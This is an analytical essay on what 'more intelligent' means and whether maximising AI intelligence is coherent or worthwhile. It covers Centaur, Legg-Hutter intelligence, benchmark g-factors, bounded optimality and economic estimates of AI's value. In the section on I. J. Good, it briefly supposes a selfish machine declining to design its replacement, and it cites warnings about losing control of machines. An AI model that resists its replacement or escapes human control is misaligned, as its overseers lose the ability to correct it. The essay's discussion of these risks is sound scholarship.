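McCarthy wrote in 2007 that human chess players divide a position into parts, analyse each part and consider how the parts interact. Chess programs treated the position as a whole and made up for it with thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times in the case of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. He concluded that when a computer needs far more computation than a person to do equally well, its designers have not understood the mechanisms needed to do the task efficiently. He saw the same lack of understanding in Go, which programs then played very badly. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, but Da Pelo and colleagues count it among the systems from which we learn nothing about how humans plan.

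Mathematics now has a more extreme example. In *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, Neuroskeptic (2026) rewrote a planned post about AI and the mind after AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long. No mathematician could hold it in mind, so the AI that produced it is unlikely to be a close model of how mathematicians think.

### Centaur

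Centaur, an ambitious recent attempt to model the mind, is a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Its lead developer, Marcel Binz, told BBC Science Focus that the ultimate goal was to understand human cognition, and that one way to do so was to build models that reproduce "whatever is going on in the human mind".

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started with Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta. They took 160 experiments, in which 60,092 participants made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote them as text. They then trained the model to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained extra ones, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals.

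They then tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had held back and on experiments that were not in the training data. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. A model that gave every actual choice a probability of about 64% would score 0.44, and one that gave about 56% would score 0.58.

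| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur made better predictions than psychologists' task-specific models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. This is an achievement, but most of the criticism concerns how Centaur makes its predictions and whether they explain anything.

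Centaur may rely on habits in people's choices and make little use of the task. People often repeat their last answer or alternate between two, and a model can use these patterns to predict choices without any information about what the answers mean. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat the specialised models even with no task in its input, but did worse than those models on some tasks when the history of choices was removed.

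Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they deleted everything except the choices, it beat the specialised models on two. They concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions.

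The result with the false order is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the transcript showed one who kept disobeying the order, so a good predictor should have predicted more disobedience. Deleting the instructions also left a lot of information, including the points people won. The test with only the choices is harder to dismiss. Still, Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every case, so it must have used some of the information about the task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the broader programme but enough to "shift the burden of proof".

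Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like them. In one game, the first of two slot machines pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swap after 50 turns. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right on most turns, because people mostly stick with a machine that pays. But if it plays by itself, it will never switch. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play this game with its own earlier choices as input. It adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama, which lacked Centaur's training on human choices, predicted people's choices less accurately but switched machines more like people do.

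Namazova and colleagues found another failure in a game where players have either one or six free choices left. People explore more when they have six, since they will have time to use what they learn, but Centaur did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on the same game and reported that it explored about as much as people and scored about as well, averaging 54.1 points against their 52.8. The teams measured different things, and both findings could be correct, because a player can earn a human-like total without adjusting to the number of turns left as a human would.

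Centaur's memory is even less human. Science (2025) reported complaints that it could recall far too many digits for a human and react at superhuman speed. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues also found large differences between Centaur and people in short-term memory and reaction times, according to the University of Bristol. *Centaur: A model without a theory* describes the model's behaviour under some simple manipulations as wildly implausible, and attributes this to its lacking the basic limits on human thought.

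### Comparisons with brain recordings

If a model's behaviour cannot settle how it works, comparing the model with the brain might help. Binz and colleagues used brain scans of 94 people playing a two-stage game. In one version, the player picks a spaceship, which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time, and then picks an alien who may hand over treasure. Suppose ship A flies to its less usual planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will choose A again, while one who thinks about the routes will choose ship B, which usually goes to that planet. Most people use a mix of both strategies.

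The participants in the scanner saw versions with different stories, neither of which was in Centaur's training data. For each person and brain region, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicted brain activity from Centaur's internal numbers before each choice and after each result. They fitted it to two blocks of scans and tested it on a third. Centaur's numbers predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. In a second comparison, with five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage was tiny and only just statistically significant.

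Da Pelo and colleagues object that a model and a brain can show related patterns simply because both are doing the same task. They found that a procedure that used none of a model's internal numbers could also produce high similarity to the scans. They then gave five other language models written information about the two-stage game, without training them on human choices, and some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Neither comparison was an exact replication. For example, they had to estimate the models' probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times, and they warn against treating the scores as strictly equivalent to Centaur's.

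They also checked Centaur against the mechanisms that psychologists think people use in this game. Centaur can keep information from the first choice until the result, but it has no limit comparable to the three or four items, roughly, that people can hold in mind. It also has no explicit representation of the routes. By their weighting, it has one sixth of the required structure. That score may be a little harsh, because it marks Centaur down for failing to learn during the game on the grounds that its parameters stay fixed, yet its predictions do change as the transcript gets longer. Even with a more generous score, Centaur would still lack a human-like limit on memory.

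In 1958 Newell and colleagues could argue that their program was the only one that worked. There are now many capable language models, and if several of them predict human behaviour about equally well, the success of one is not much evidence that human thinking works the same way.

### From prediction to explanation

The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest told The New York Times (2025) that prediction was "a red herring" in Centaur's case, because its designers had not built it on any theory of how the mind works. Binz and colleagues presumably agree that prediction is not enough, since they call the model a first step towards a theory and show what a second step might look like.

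The researchers used data from an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They gave the data to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, which suggested that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. This rule fitted the data better than the three explanations in the original study, but Centaur's predictions were better still. In all the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and trusting the best expert. On a measure where lower is better, the original rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the new formula 71.7.

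The new formula fits on one line, and a psychologist can test it on other people. The researchers found it partly by using Centaur to identify which choices were predictable and so worth re-examining. This is probably the best evidence that such models can help people understand the mind, though it is a single case from a simple experiment.

### AI as a tool for theory

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, think that the attempt to copy the mind is a mistake. They accept that thinking may be a kind of computation, but deny that engineers can reproduce it by training machines on human behaviour.

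Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and free access to any learning method, present or future. She must find a program that is human-like in a weak sense: it picks things a person might do noticeably more often than chance would. They prove that this task is NP-hard, which roughly means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. As situations become more complex, the task would soon require more resources than are available. Real engineers have worse data than Dr Ingenia, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and that people who mistake it for a mind will understand themselves less well. In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, Guest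 (2026) adds that hiding the human thought involved in AI distorts cognitive science.

The proof is limited because NP-hardness concerns the general problem, including its worst cases, and human behaviour may have regularities that make it much easier to learn. McCarthy made a related point in 2007 when he noted that people often solve problems of this kind much faster than the general methods guarantee, and that AI needs to find the easier cases. Applying the proof to people would require showing that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

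Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that cognitive science has explained very little about the mechanisms behind open-ended language, flexible reasoning or creativity, and that language models finally provide working examples. Sripada suggests that the models and people may have arrived at some of the same principles. That is possible, but a working example shows only one way to produce an ability, and people may produce it in another.

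The positive half of van Rooij and colleagues' proposal is that psychologists should use the mathematics of computation to test theories, whether or not anyone builds a machine. This does not depend on their proof. Suppose a theory holds that people choose dinner guests by comparing every possible group of their 40 friends. There are about 1.1 trillion such groups, and comparing them at one per second would take roughly 35,000 years. So the theory is wrong, or at least incomplete, and a psychologist can work this out by hand. The work on expert ratings is not so far from this ideal, since the theory it produced was a short formula, not Centaur itself.

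### Human limits and the maximisation claim

A model of people has to be able to do what they do. Binz and colleagues also trained a smaller version of Centaur, which predicted people's behaviour well in experiments like those it was trained on but less reliably in new ones. Up to a point, a more capable model may therefore be more useful for understanding the mind.

But Centaur's advantage over Llama came from training on data about people, which required only a small number of extra parameters. Some of its worst failures as a model of people came from performing better than people do. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, so a machine that models them has to fail at the eighth or ninth digit, and preferably make the same mistakes they make. A machine with a perfect memory would be less useful to a psychologist who studies forgetting, even though it would be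 more useful in an office.

A machine far more intelligent than humans could perhaps imitate human limits on purpose, as a strong chess player can play badly against a child, and its predictions of human behaviour might be excellent. But the strong player's bad moves do not come from the same thoughts as the child's, so a psychologist who studied those moves to learn how children think could easily be misled.

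More intelligent machines could still help as research assistants, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it suggested a rule. This is a good reason to want more capable AI, but only as a research instrument, and only as intelligent as the researchers' questions require. Other researchers want to understand intelligence in general, which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers an achievement to be proud of. For them, a machine that thinks quite unlike a person could be a valuable comparison, if they can work out how it thinks. Binz and colleagues have not yet worked out how Centaur thinks, but hope to do so in future work.

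## What "more intelligent" means and whether it can be maximised

A machine that can repeat a thousand digits after hearing them once has a better memory than any person, but few people would call it more intelligent on that evidence alone. They would want to know how well it does on many other tasks, and would then have to combine the results into one judgement. Premise 1 of the argument for maximisation, that intelligence comes in degrees and that people can increase it, assumes that there is a sound way to combine them.

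### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known attempt is Legg and Hutter's formula in *Universal Intelligence*. They pictured an agent that repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a reward from its environment. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. An agent that always guesses one head will be right half the time, while one that guesses at random will be right a third of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

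An agent's intelligence, on their definition, is the reward it can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, or strictly its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, including its rule for giving rewards |
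| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| Σ | The sum over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

There are infinitely many of these environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones, using Kolmogorov complexity, K, to measure simplicity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it by repeating one step. A trillion random digits would almost certainly need a program about as long as the digits.

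They favoured simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best one. If an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k goes from 1 to 4, but its next number is 58. When simple environments are given more weight, an agent that expects 10 will usually do better than one that expects 58.

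The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because chess is only one environment, and not an especially simple one. They pointed out that a basic program with a table of which actions led to rewards would score higher. They weren't sure how well humans would do, because so much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

The measure also treats all objectives alike, so an environment that rewards cruelty has the same weight as an equally simple one that rewards kindness. This fits the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

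AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had already described, has the highest possible score. Before each action, it considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over all possible futures.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. Suppose a programmer has found a 500-bit program that describes some environment. To be sure that K is 500, the programmer would have to run every shorter program and check that none describes the same environment. Some of those programs would still be running a year later, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. The programmer therefore knows that K is at most 500, but may never find out whether it is lower. Even with the correct values of K, working through all the possible futures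 would take far too long. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore looked for a practical test that only approximates the measure.

### How the ranking depends on the weights

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game. Agent B scores 0.4 in the maze and 0.8 in the card game. If the shortest program for the maze is 1 bit long and the shortest for the card game is 2 bits long, the maze has a weight of 1/2 and the card game a weight of 1/4. (Real programs would be much longer, but only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking.) The totals are:

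- A: 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.50
- B: 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.40

With the weights swapped, they are:

- A: 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.325
- B: 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.50

A is more intelligent in the first case and B in the second, although neither agent has changed. A leads only if the maze's weight is more than 1.2 times the card game's.

Changing the programming language can swap the weights, because the length of a program depends on the language it is in, or more precisely on the reference machine, an abstract computer that Legg and Hutter use to run all the programs. Mazes have short programs in a language with a built-in command for drawing them, while card games would have short programs in a language designed by card players. Adding a translator of fixed length always makes it possible to translate from one language to another, so changing the language can change K only by a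 limited amount. But each extra bit in K halves the weight, so a translator of just 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024, far more than it takes for A and B to change places.

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that the ranking could depend on the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that a suitable reference machine can make AIXI's score almost as low as possible and any computable agent's score almost as high as possible, even if that agent does nothing.

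In one of their proofs, AIXI uses an ordinary reference machine and is assumed to always start by going left. In one possible environment, going left first means no reward ever again, while any other first move earns the full reward forever. If the weights put 99.9% on this environment and share the other 0.1% among all the rest, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that goes right and then sits still scores at least 0.999.

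An agent may never recover from bad weights, whereas a system that only makes predictions will see its mistakes and correct them. For example, an agent whose weights make it nearly certain that standing up leads to endless misery will stay in its chair and never discover that standing up is harmless. Leike and Hutter call such weights a dogmatic prior, and they showed that one can keep AIXI following any computable policy, provided that the policy's expected rewards don't fall too close to zero.

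These reference machines could be dismissed as rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal was to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". That seems right as mathematics, though it does not follow that every choice of weights is equally sensible.

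Simplicity is not an obvious guide to importance either. Noughts and crosses has a much shorter description than paediatrics, so the formula gives it far more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to set the weights.

Getting rid of the weights doesn't help. Without them, one agent is better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, no agent is better than any other in this sense. However badly an agent behaves, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes the alternatives. On a small number of tasks, though, one agent can be better than the others in this sense. An agent that scored 0.95 in the maze and 0.85 in the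 card game would beat both A and B whatever the weights.

### Chollet's and Klotz's alternatives

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks it is a mistake to look for a universal scale. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The definition takes into account what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how different the test is from the practice. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn a new card game. The first needs 50 practice games to become a decent player, and the second needs 10,000. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent, even if the second eventually becomes the stronger player after a million practice games.

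Chollet separates intelligence from skill because developers can use enough training data or built-in knowledge to make a program excellent at almost any task they know about in advance, without making it any better at handling something new. Legg and Hutter's measure also favours quick learners, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards in the meantime, but it doesn't adjust for what the agent already knew.

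Chollet also argued that human intelligence is much less general than it looks. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions and, with more difficulty, in three, but are more or less helpless in four. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which any two methods of solving problems do equally well on average over every possible problem. One method can beat another only if some problems count for more, and Chollet considered the value of one range of tasks over another to be "entirely subjective". He recommended using tasks that matter to humans.

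Legg and Hutter, who devised the universal measure, now interpret it less strictly. Writing with Genewein and other colleagues, they said that they use it to give their discussion some formal grounding and do not mean it literally. They allow that someone could limit the tasks to those of current and future human interest, although a strict limit would remove many of AIXI's guarantees.

Chollet's definition also requires a choice of tasks. His own test, ARC, uses visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure a system's skill at one type of puzzle rather than its general intelligence. Chollet would probably not be much troubled by this, because he wanted a definition that researchers could use and did not claim that his was the only correct one.

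Klotz, who is mainly interested in whether general intelligence helps a species to survive, makes a more radical objection. Under all these definitions, intelligence is a property a system has in every context. Klotz instead regards it as a "thick evaluation" of behaviour in context, meaning a judgement that both describes and assesses, as when we call someone brave. So the same behaviour, such as correcting everyone's arithmetic, might seem clever in an exam hall but foolish at a funeral.

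If Klotz is right, a machine doesn't carry a fixed amount of intelligence from one situation to another, so there is nothing to maximise in general. People could still judge which of two machines behaves more intelligently in a particular situation. They could also combine these judgements across the situations they care about, but they would again have to choose how much weight to give each one.

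### Whether abilities lie on one scale

Russell wrote in 2022 that AI systems' abilities differ so much that a single scale of intelligence is "completely inapplicable" to them. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan at all, and the reverse is true of a chess program. He inferred that there will be no single moment at which AI overtakes human intelligence. By the time machines can do everything people can, they will already be far ahead in many areas because of their speed and memory.

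The usual reply is that different abilities tend to rise together. Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and they call the common element the general factor, or g. Language models now seem to show a similar pattern.

The most careful recent evidence comes from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which analysed twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. They included tests of academic knowledge, scientific coding, following instructions and paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. Zhu also looked for hidden factors that could explain the pattern, and the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

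*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores among 156 models. This confirmation is less independent than it seems, because the scores came from the same organisation, Artificial Analysis. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of other collections of tests, which also found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

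Correlations like these can arise without any general ability. If a school tested all its pupils, aged 6 to 16, in spelling and the long jump, the scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at both. Similarly, newer language models are better at almost everything because their developers have had more computing power, more data and better methods, and have worked on many skills at once. In Zhu's data, the release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor.

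To get round this, Zhu removed the effect of release date, much as one might compare only pupils of the same age. The main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Only 96 model versions had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the true fall could be zero or twice as large. The main factor was still dominant, so improvement over time does not seem to be the whole explanation.

Zhu also tried to predict the models' scores on tests of economically useful work from their scores on the other benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. A single number therefore leaves out some real differences between models, but not many.

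Other results are less clear. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, although some correlations in that study may rest on as few as five models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as two tests of the same ability. That fits a general factor, but it could also mean that the tests don't distinguish well between abilities. Benchmarks for the same aspect of safety often agreed only weakly, so whatever makes capability scores agree does not have the same effect on safety scores.

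Russell's objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2022. His examples were programs with one purpose, but today's leading models can write code, answer questions about chemistry and plan a series of actions. For them, "more intelligent" is a reasonable shorthand, just as "fitter" is for athletes. Chollet, who uses the same comparison, notes that people who run fast also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so we could calculate a general factor of physical fitness. But those tests all suit the human body, and doing well on them does not mean a person could survive in a very different environment, such as the surface of Venus.

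The shorthand "more intelligent" is least reliable at the extremes, and maximising intelligence means seeking an extreme. Tall people tend to be heavy, but the tallest person in a country is rarely the heaviest. Similarly, two measures of intelligence could rank nearly every pair of today's models the same way and still disagree about which possible machine would be the most intelligent.

### Limited time and energy

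Neither Υ nor a benchmark average has to account for how much computation a machine uses. Legg and Hutter left this out deliberately. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not make us call it more intelligent than the human. They thought AI researchers should look for the most intelligence per unit of computing power, but considered this a question of efficiency.

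Anyone who wants to build intelligent machines has to account for the computing they need. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian pointed out that a perfectly rational agent, which always takes the best action at once, cannot exist in any interesting environment because working out the best action takes time. AI researchers had often settled for programs that get the right answer eventually. A chess program of this kind will find the right move but "may take 10^50 times too long to do so".

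Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality as a better aim. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same computer in the same environment. They illustrated the idea with an automated mail-sorting facility. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a letter arrives every half second. A careful program takes a full second to read an address and gets 99% right, while a quick program takes a tenth of a second and gets 95% right. The careful program can read only every other letter, so it sorts 49.5% of the mail correctly, compared with 95% for the quick one. On a computer ten times as fast, the careful program would keep up with the letters and be the better choice.

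So the most intelligent program available is often not the best one for a job. OpenAI's finance chief advised customers to ask how much intelligence a job needs. Chollet observed that people with a practical problem usually want a good enough result that uses the fewest resources, rather than the best possible result.

It would help if an intelligent machine could decide how hard to think about each problem. Machines can do this to some extent. Chess programs, for example, have long used simple rules to limit how far they look ahead. But making this decision also takes thought, and Russell and Subramanian note that finding the ideal amount of thinking is often harder than solving the original problem.

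An agent can also be short of knowledge. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says you would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI would start out knowing nothing about roads. Google's self-driving system already knew a great deal about them, though it would do worse than AIXI at anything unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data. They accept that a more specialised program might still do better on a particular set of tests, and that AIXI is certain to outperform it only once the set is broad enough.

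Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload is falling by a factor of at least four each year. If that continued, a job that now needs $1 billion of computing would cost about $250,000 in six years. But the quick programs would become cheaper at the same rate, so they would keep their advantage on simple jobs.

### What "maximise" can mean

Without a limit on computing resources, nobody could build the most intelligent machine, even if everyone agreed on the weights. Leike and Hutter note that on Legg and Hutter's measure, no computable agent can equal AIXI's score, but computable agents can get as close to it as we like. For any machine we build, a slightly better one is therefore possible, just as there is no largest number below 1.

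The measure also has an upper limit. Even AIXI scores less than 1, so if intelligence means Υ, nobody can drive it "to infinity" as Andreessen wants. He could choose an unlimited scale, like that of chess ratings, but changing the scale would not make the machines more capable.

Maximising intelligence is a well-defined goal once someone has chosen the tasks, their weights and a budget. If a program scores s₁, s₂, … on tasks with weights w₁, w₂, …, then maximising intelligence means finding a program within the budget that has the highest total w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …. A given computer can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the highest total, even if nobody can find it.

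Suppose the card game counts for twice as much as the maze, so agent B beats agent A by 0.50 to 0.325. If A costs $1 an hour to run and B costs $3, then A is the most intelligent agent we can afford on a budget of $2 an hour, but with $3 we could afford B.

Premise 1 is true in the limited sense that people can compare machines on tasks they have chosen, and can make better ones. Common tests often rank today's language models in much the same way. This is enough for the goal claim, but the maximisation claim needs more, because "as intelligent as possible" could describe very different machines depending on how the tasks are weighted and on the budget, and the idea of intelligence gives no basis for choosing between them.

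In practice, the people who choose how to weight different abilities are mostly those who design benchmarks and the companies that decide what to train their models to do and how much to spend. According to Zhu, leaderboards influence what organisations buy and what regulators look at. An equal average of the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's study would give a third of the weight to economically useful work and none to looking after a toddler. That may be reasonable for a company choosing software, but parents would probably want different weights, and few of them have any say.

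## The argument that intelligence is the source of human benefits

Most people who want intelligent machines want them for cures, cheap energy or an end to poverty, not for a high score on a chosen set of tasks. They expect machine intelligence to provide these things because they believe human intelligence provided the medicine, farming and engineering we already have. Premise 2 of the argument for maximisation states this belief as the claim that intelligence is the source of most human benefits.

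### The last invention

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, gave the idea its most famous form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that it would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

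Good (1962) had earlier noticed a weak step in this reasoning, since a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict.

Good's remark about the last invention applies only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Good 1964*, from flyingpenguin, quotes the remark in full. Gizmodo and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* both end the quotation before this condition, which makes the remark sound like a promise. With the condition, the remark depends on premise 4, that the machine's intelligence will serve ends that people have reason to want.

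Even if the machine is docile, Good's argument concerns only who does the inventing. If the argument is right, people could leave invention to machines, but we would still need a reason to think that inventions are what make people's lives better.

### Civilisation as a product of intelligence

Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark both argue that civilisation is a product of intelligence, so machines that add to human intelligence could help civilisation flourish, provided people keep them beneficial. The argument rests on a comparison with other animals. Many are stronger or faster than we are, but none has built a hospital, and the most obvious difference is in what we can work out, plan and teach one another.

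Klotz, who sets out this case before attacking it, adds evidence that cognitive ability is among the strongest predictors of a person's education, income and occupation, and that bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates.

Evidence about individuals can mislead because some of what intelligence does for its owner comes at someone else's expense. If two people apply for one job, the cleverer applicant may get it, but making both of them cleverer would not create a second job. The comparison with other animals has a similar problem. Russell writes that our intelligence gives us power over other species, but he means this as a warning that machines more intelligent than people might have the same power over us.

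### Russell's estimate

Russell also estimated the potential value of general-purpose AI, which he defined as systems that quickly learn to do well at any task that people can do well. He based the estimate on the goal of giving everyone on Earth the living standard of someone at the 88th percentile in the United States, and set aside grander hopes such as living forever. To meet that goal, annual world output would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion, a gain of $674 trillion.

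Economists turn a stream of yearly gains into a single sum by discounting the later ones, as reinforcement learning does with later rewards. At a discount rate of 5%, $674 trillion that arrives in a year's time is worth about $642 trillion today, and the same amount a year later is worth about $611 trillion. If the gains continue forever, their total value in trillions of dollars is:

674/1.05 + 674/1.05² + 674/1.05³ + … = 674/0.05 = 13,480

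An immediate gain would be worth about $13.5 quadrillion. Russell gives lower figures of $9.4 quadrillion if the technology takes ten years to phase in and $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. With a discount rate of 3%, the immediate gain would be worth about $22.5 quadrillion, and with a rate of 10%, about $6.7 quadrillion.

World output per person has grown tenfold before, between 1820 and 2010, at about 1.2% a year. That growth needed railways, electricity, computers and many other inventions. Russell assumes no further inventions of this kind, only machines that apply existing knowledge more effectively and on a larger scale. Reaching $750 trillion would still require growth of about 26% a year over ten years, or about 12% a year over twenty.

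The goal is to benefit everyone, but the calculation measures only total world output, which would reach $750 trillion even if a tenth of the population received the entire gain. Russell warned that companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology. Andreessen is more optimistic, citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value and the rest goes to society. That is some reassurance about the companies that build AI, but the estimate describes past technologies, which most people could buy because they were earning wages. General-purpose AI might do the work that people are now paid for.

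Some things would remain scarce even if people shared the gains equally. Russell expects land, human attention and perhaps raw materials to become relatively more expensive. A family whose income rises tenfold cannot buy a bigger house by the sea if everyone else's income has also risen tenfold and there is no more coastline than before.

The estimate also assumes that people stay in control of the machines, though Russell argues in the same essay that the standard model makes a loss of control almost inevitable. The $13.5 quadrillion is the value of success, so the expected value of trying is lower. If the chance of success were 60% and failure left the world as it is, the expected value would be $8.1 quadrillion. It would be lower still if failure could leave people worse off.

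This argument strongly supports the goal claim, because even a small fraction of $13.5 quadrillion is an enormous sum. It supports the maximisation claim much less, because Russell's figure covers machines that can do what skilled people and organisations do and includes nothing for intelligence beyond that.

### Counting the cost of delay

If the gain is worth about $13.5 quadrillion today, a one-year delay costs about $640 trillion. Andreessen makes a similar argument about lives. He thinks that AI could prevent many common kinds of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so any slowing of AI will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". In his manifesto, he also describes intelligence and energy as the two main resources behind growth, since intelligence supplies ideas and energy supplies the power to make them real. He hopes that driving "both to infinity" will make all physical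 goods as cheap as pencils and support a population of 50 billion or more.

Andreessen is right that delay can kill. If a drug regulator spends an extra year checking a good drug, some patients die whom the drug would have saved. But approving a dangerous drug too soon also kills patients, and without trials nobody can tell the good drugs from the dangerous ones. Andreessen counts the lives that faster AI would save but not any deaths it might cause.

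On Russell's figures, with a 5% discount rate, a year's delay reduces the value of success by a little under 5%. If failure would leave the world as it is, the delay is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by more than a twentieth of its original level, for example from 80% to more than 84%. If failure would be a disaster, a smaller improvement would be enough.

### *Astronomical Waste*

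In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated a far larger loss from delay but still concluded that safety matters more than speed. His estimate starts from the unused energy of stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If a lifetime is about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10²³ possible lives, or more than 10¹³ per second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

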